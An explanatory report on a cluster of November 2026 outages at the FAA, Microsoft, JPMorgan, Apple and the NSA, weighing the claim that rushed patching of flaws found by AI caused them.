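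The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, of which 9,082 were by major airlines. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132 that day, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. This is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so FlightAware probably left out most of the roughly 3,400 cancellations by smaller operators. Bloomberg's *L3Harris Finds Itself Back in the Spotlight After ATC Meltdown* gives more than 17,000 cancellations by Sunday, and The Straits Times gives more than 18,000 over three days. These totals are larger because they include the weekend, when aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

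None of these figures measures the effect of the router alone. The FAA warned that the ground stop had not directly caused every cancellation, and airlines cancel some flights on any day.

### Microsoft and JPMorgan

The day before the ground stop, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for almost 24 hours. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and that about 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes the email service.

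The fault was in an update to Microsoft's gateway servers, the machines that pass users' requests to its services. Microsoft had begun installing the update in July, and it had run for more than three months without trouble. It contained a flaw called lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Processors with more cores run more tasks at once, so more tasks wait, and Microsoft's newest machines were the most vulnerable. Microsoft had tested the update mostly on weaker machines, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains.

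About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server carried about 16% more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. At the busiest time of the American day, some servers stopped responding. The traffic management system sent their work to the others, which failed in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

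Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not because of a separate problem, which Microsoft did not explain at first, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as engineers restored it. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was months old, so engineers had to build a new update to reverse it.

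On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble making payments and using cash machines. The bank blamed a software bug. An FBI official traced the problem to a software release from that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, and transactions were back to normal by the evening. Customers of other banks also had delays when their payments involved Chase.

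### The case against the patches

The next day, Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered an explanation for the whole series of outages. He argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies are installing many repairs, or patches, at once on systems not designed for such frequent changes. Normally they test each patch before putting a system back into service. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he compared the flaws to leaks in pipes, saying there may now be 100 in a day where there used to be one a month.

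Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, similarly attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s not fine’*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that multiple patches had caused a failure in the National Security Agency's classified network, but the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*).

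WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) reports that Warner had spoken to security experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the agency, so the explanation may rest on information that is not public. He was also promoting a bill that would make companies disclose AI-related risks.

Officials and companies denied that AI had caused the failures. Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the ground stop, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Duffy said the FAA's new AI planning tool played no part, and Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was the exception. In Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026), he repeats, without giving evidence, a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that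 AI was rewriting programs faster than old systems could handle.

These denials do not settle Warner's claim, because Warner also rejected the idea that AI agents had run amok. A patch can bring down a system even if people wrote and installed it and AI only found the original flaw.

### From 163 flaws a month to 1,415

The pressure to patch is real. Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month, and the Zero Day Initiative, a group that buys and reports software flaws, counts them. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives its figures for 2026:

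| Month | New flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 163 |
| May | 138 |
| June | 208 |
| July | 621 |
| August | 398 |
| September | 972 |
| October | 1,415 |

Other counts for October 2026 differ by a few. Microsoft fixed 180 vulnerabilities in October 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Microsoft attributes much of the increase to an AI system called MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised agents look for suspicious code and check whether an attacker could exploit it. Most of these flaws would have been there anyway and nobody would have found them, so the software has probably not become eight times worse in a year.

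More patches mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a given company, the chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 180 patches and about 13% with 1,413. The real risk may grow more slowly, because Microsoft combines many fixes into one update that a company can test as a whole, or faster, if companies cut testing short to keep up.

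Microsoft's September fixes broke things, and it had to release an emergency patch to repair the damage, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. This is the clearest sign that large batches of patches can cause trouble, but it doesn't show that they caused the November outages.

Companies could install fewer patches at first. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws, but only 26 Microsoft flaws were on the US government's 2026 list of those that attackers were known to have used. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), advised companies to start with the 26. Waiting to install the others is risky because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google warned in November that attackers were using AI to work out what new updates repaired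 and build attacks on systems that lacked them.

### What each outage followed

All five of the best-known failures followed some change or maintenance, but the reason for the change is mostly unclear:

| Failure | What came before it | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A fix to gateway servers, installed from July | Unknown |
| FAA, 13 November | A new router on a new fibre line | None known |
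| JPMorgan, 16 November | A software release that morning | Unknown |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Unknown |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | Suspected by Neuberger |

The ground stop does not fit Warner's explanation. It followed physical work on the FAA's lines, and Warner accepted that it had nothing to do with patching software. Some of the confusion may have come from Mullin, who said on the night of the ground stop that the FAA had been "putting patches into the system".

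Microsoft's outage fits only in part. A fix caused it, and Microsoft began installing that fix in July, when the number of its security patches tripled. But Microsoft's public explanations don't make clear whether the fix closed a security flaw. Microsoft also installed it gradually over several weeks, which does not suggest a rush. The tests missed the problem because they used the wrong machines, so longer testing on those machines might not have helped.

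T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, said it was statistically improbable that so many failures in one week were a coincidence, while Clayton told a House committee that they probably were. The likelihood depends on how often such outages normally occur, and neither gave a figure. If outages happen independently and average one a week, a week with six or more should come about once in 32 years. If they average two a week, it should come about once in 14 months. News coverage complicates the count, because journalists who had just reported on Microsoft and the FAA were more likely to notice a few hours of trouble at a bank.

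### What would show a link

For a single outage, the organisation's own records would probably be enough. They should show whether the faulty change was a security patch, whether AI had found the flaw it repaired, and whether engineers had skipped or shortened the usual tests to install it sooner. Warner would have a strong case if JPMorgan's release on 16 November was an urgent patch that had missed a test, but the case would fail for that outage if the release was a new feature on its normal schedule.

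Researchers would need figures from many organisations to show that AI had made outages more common in general. If it had, outages should have increased after July 2026, when the number of patches jumped, and security patches should have caused most of the increase. The increase should also have been larger at organisations that installed patches fastest. If outages had increased just as much at organisations that patched slowly, another cause would be more likely, such as ageing equipment or a general increase in AI-written code.

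No one has published such a comparison. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that most of the November failures followed system upgrades that went wrong, but upgrades had been causing outages long before AI searched for flaws. Companies have little reason to release the records. Admitting that they had skipped a test could help customers or shareholders sue them, and a list of recent emergency patches would help attackers find weaknesses.
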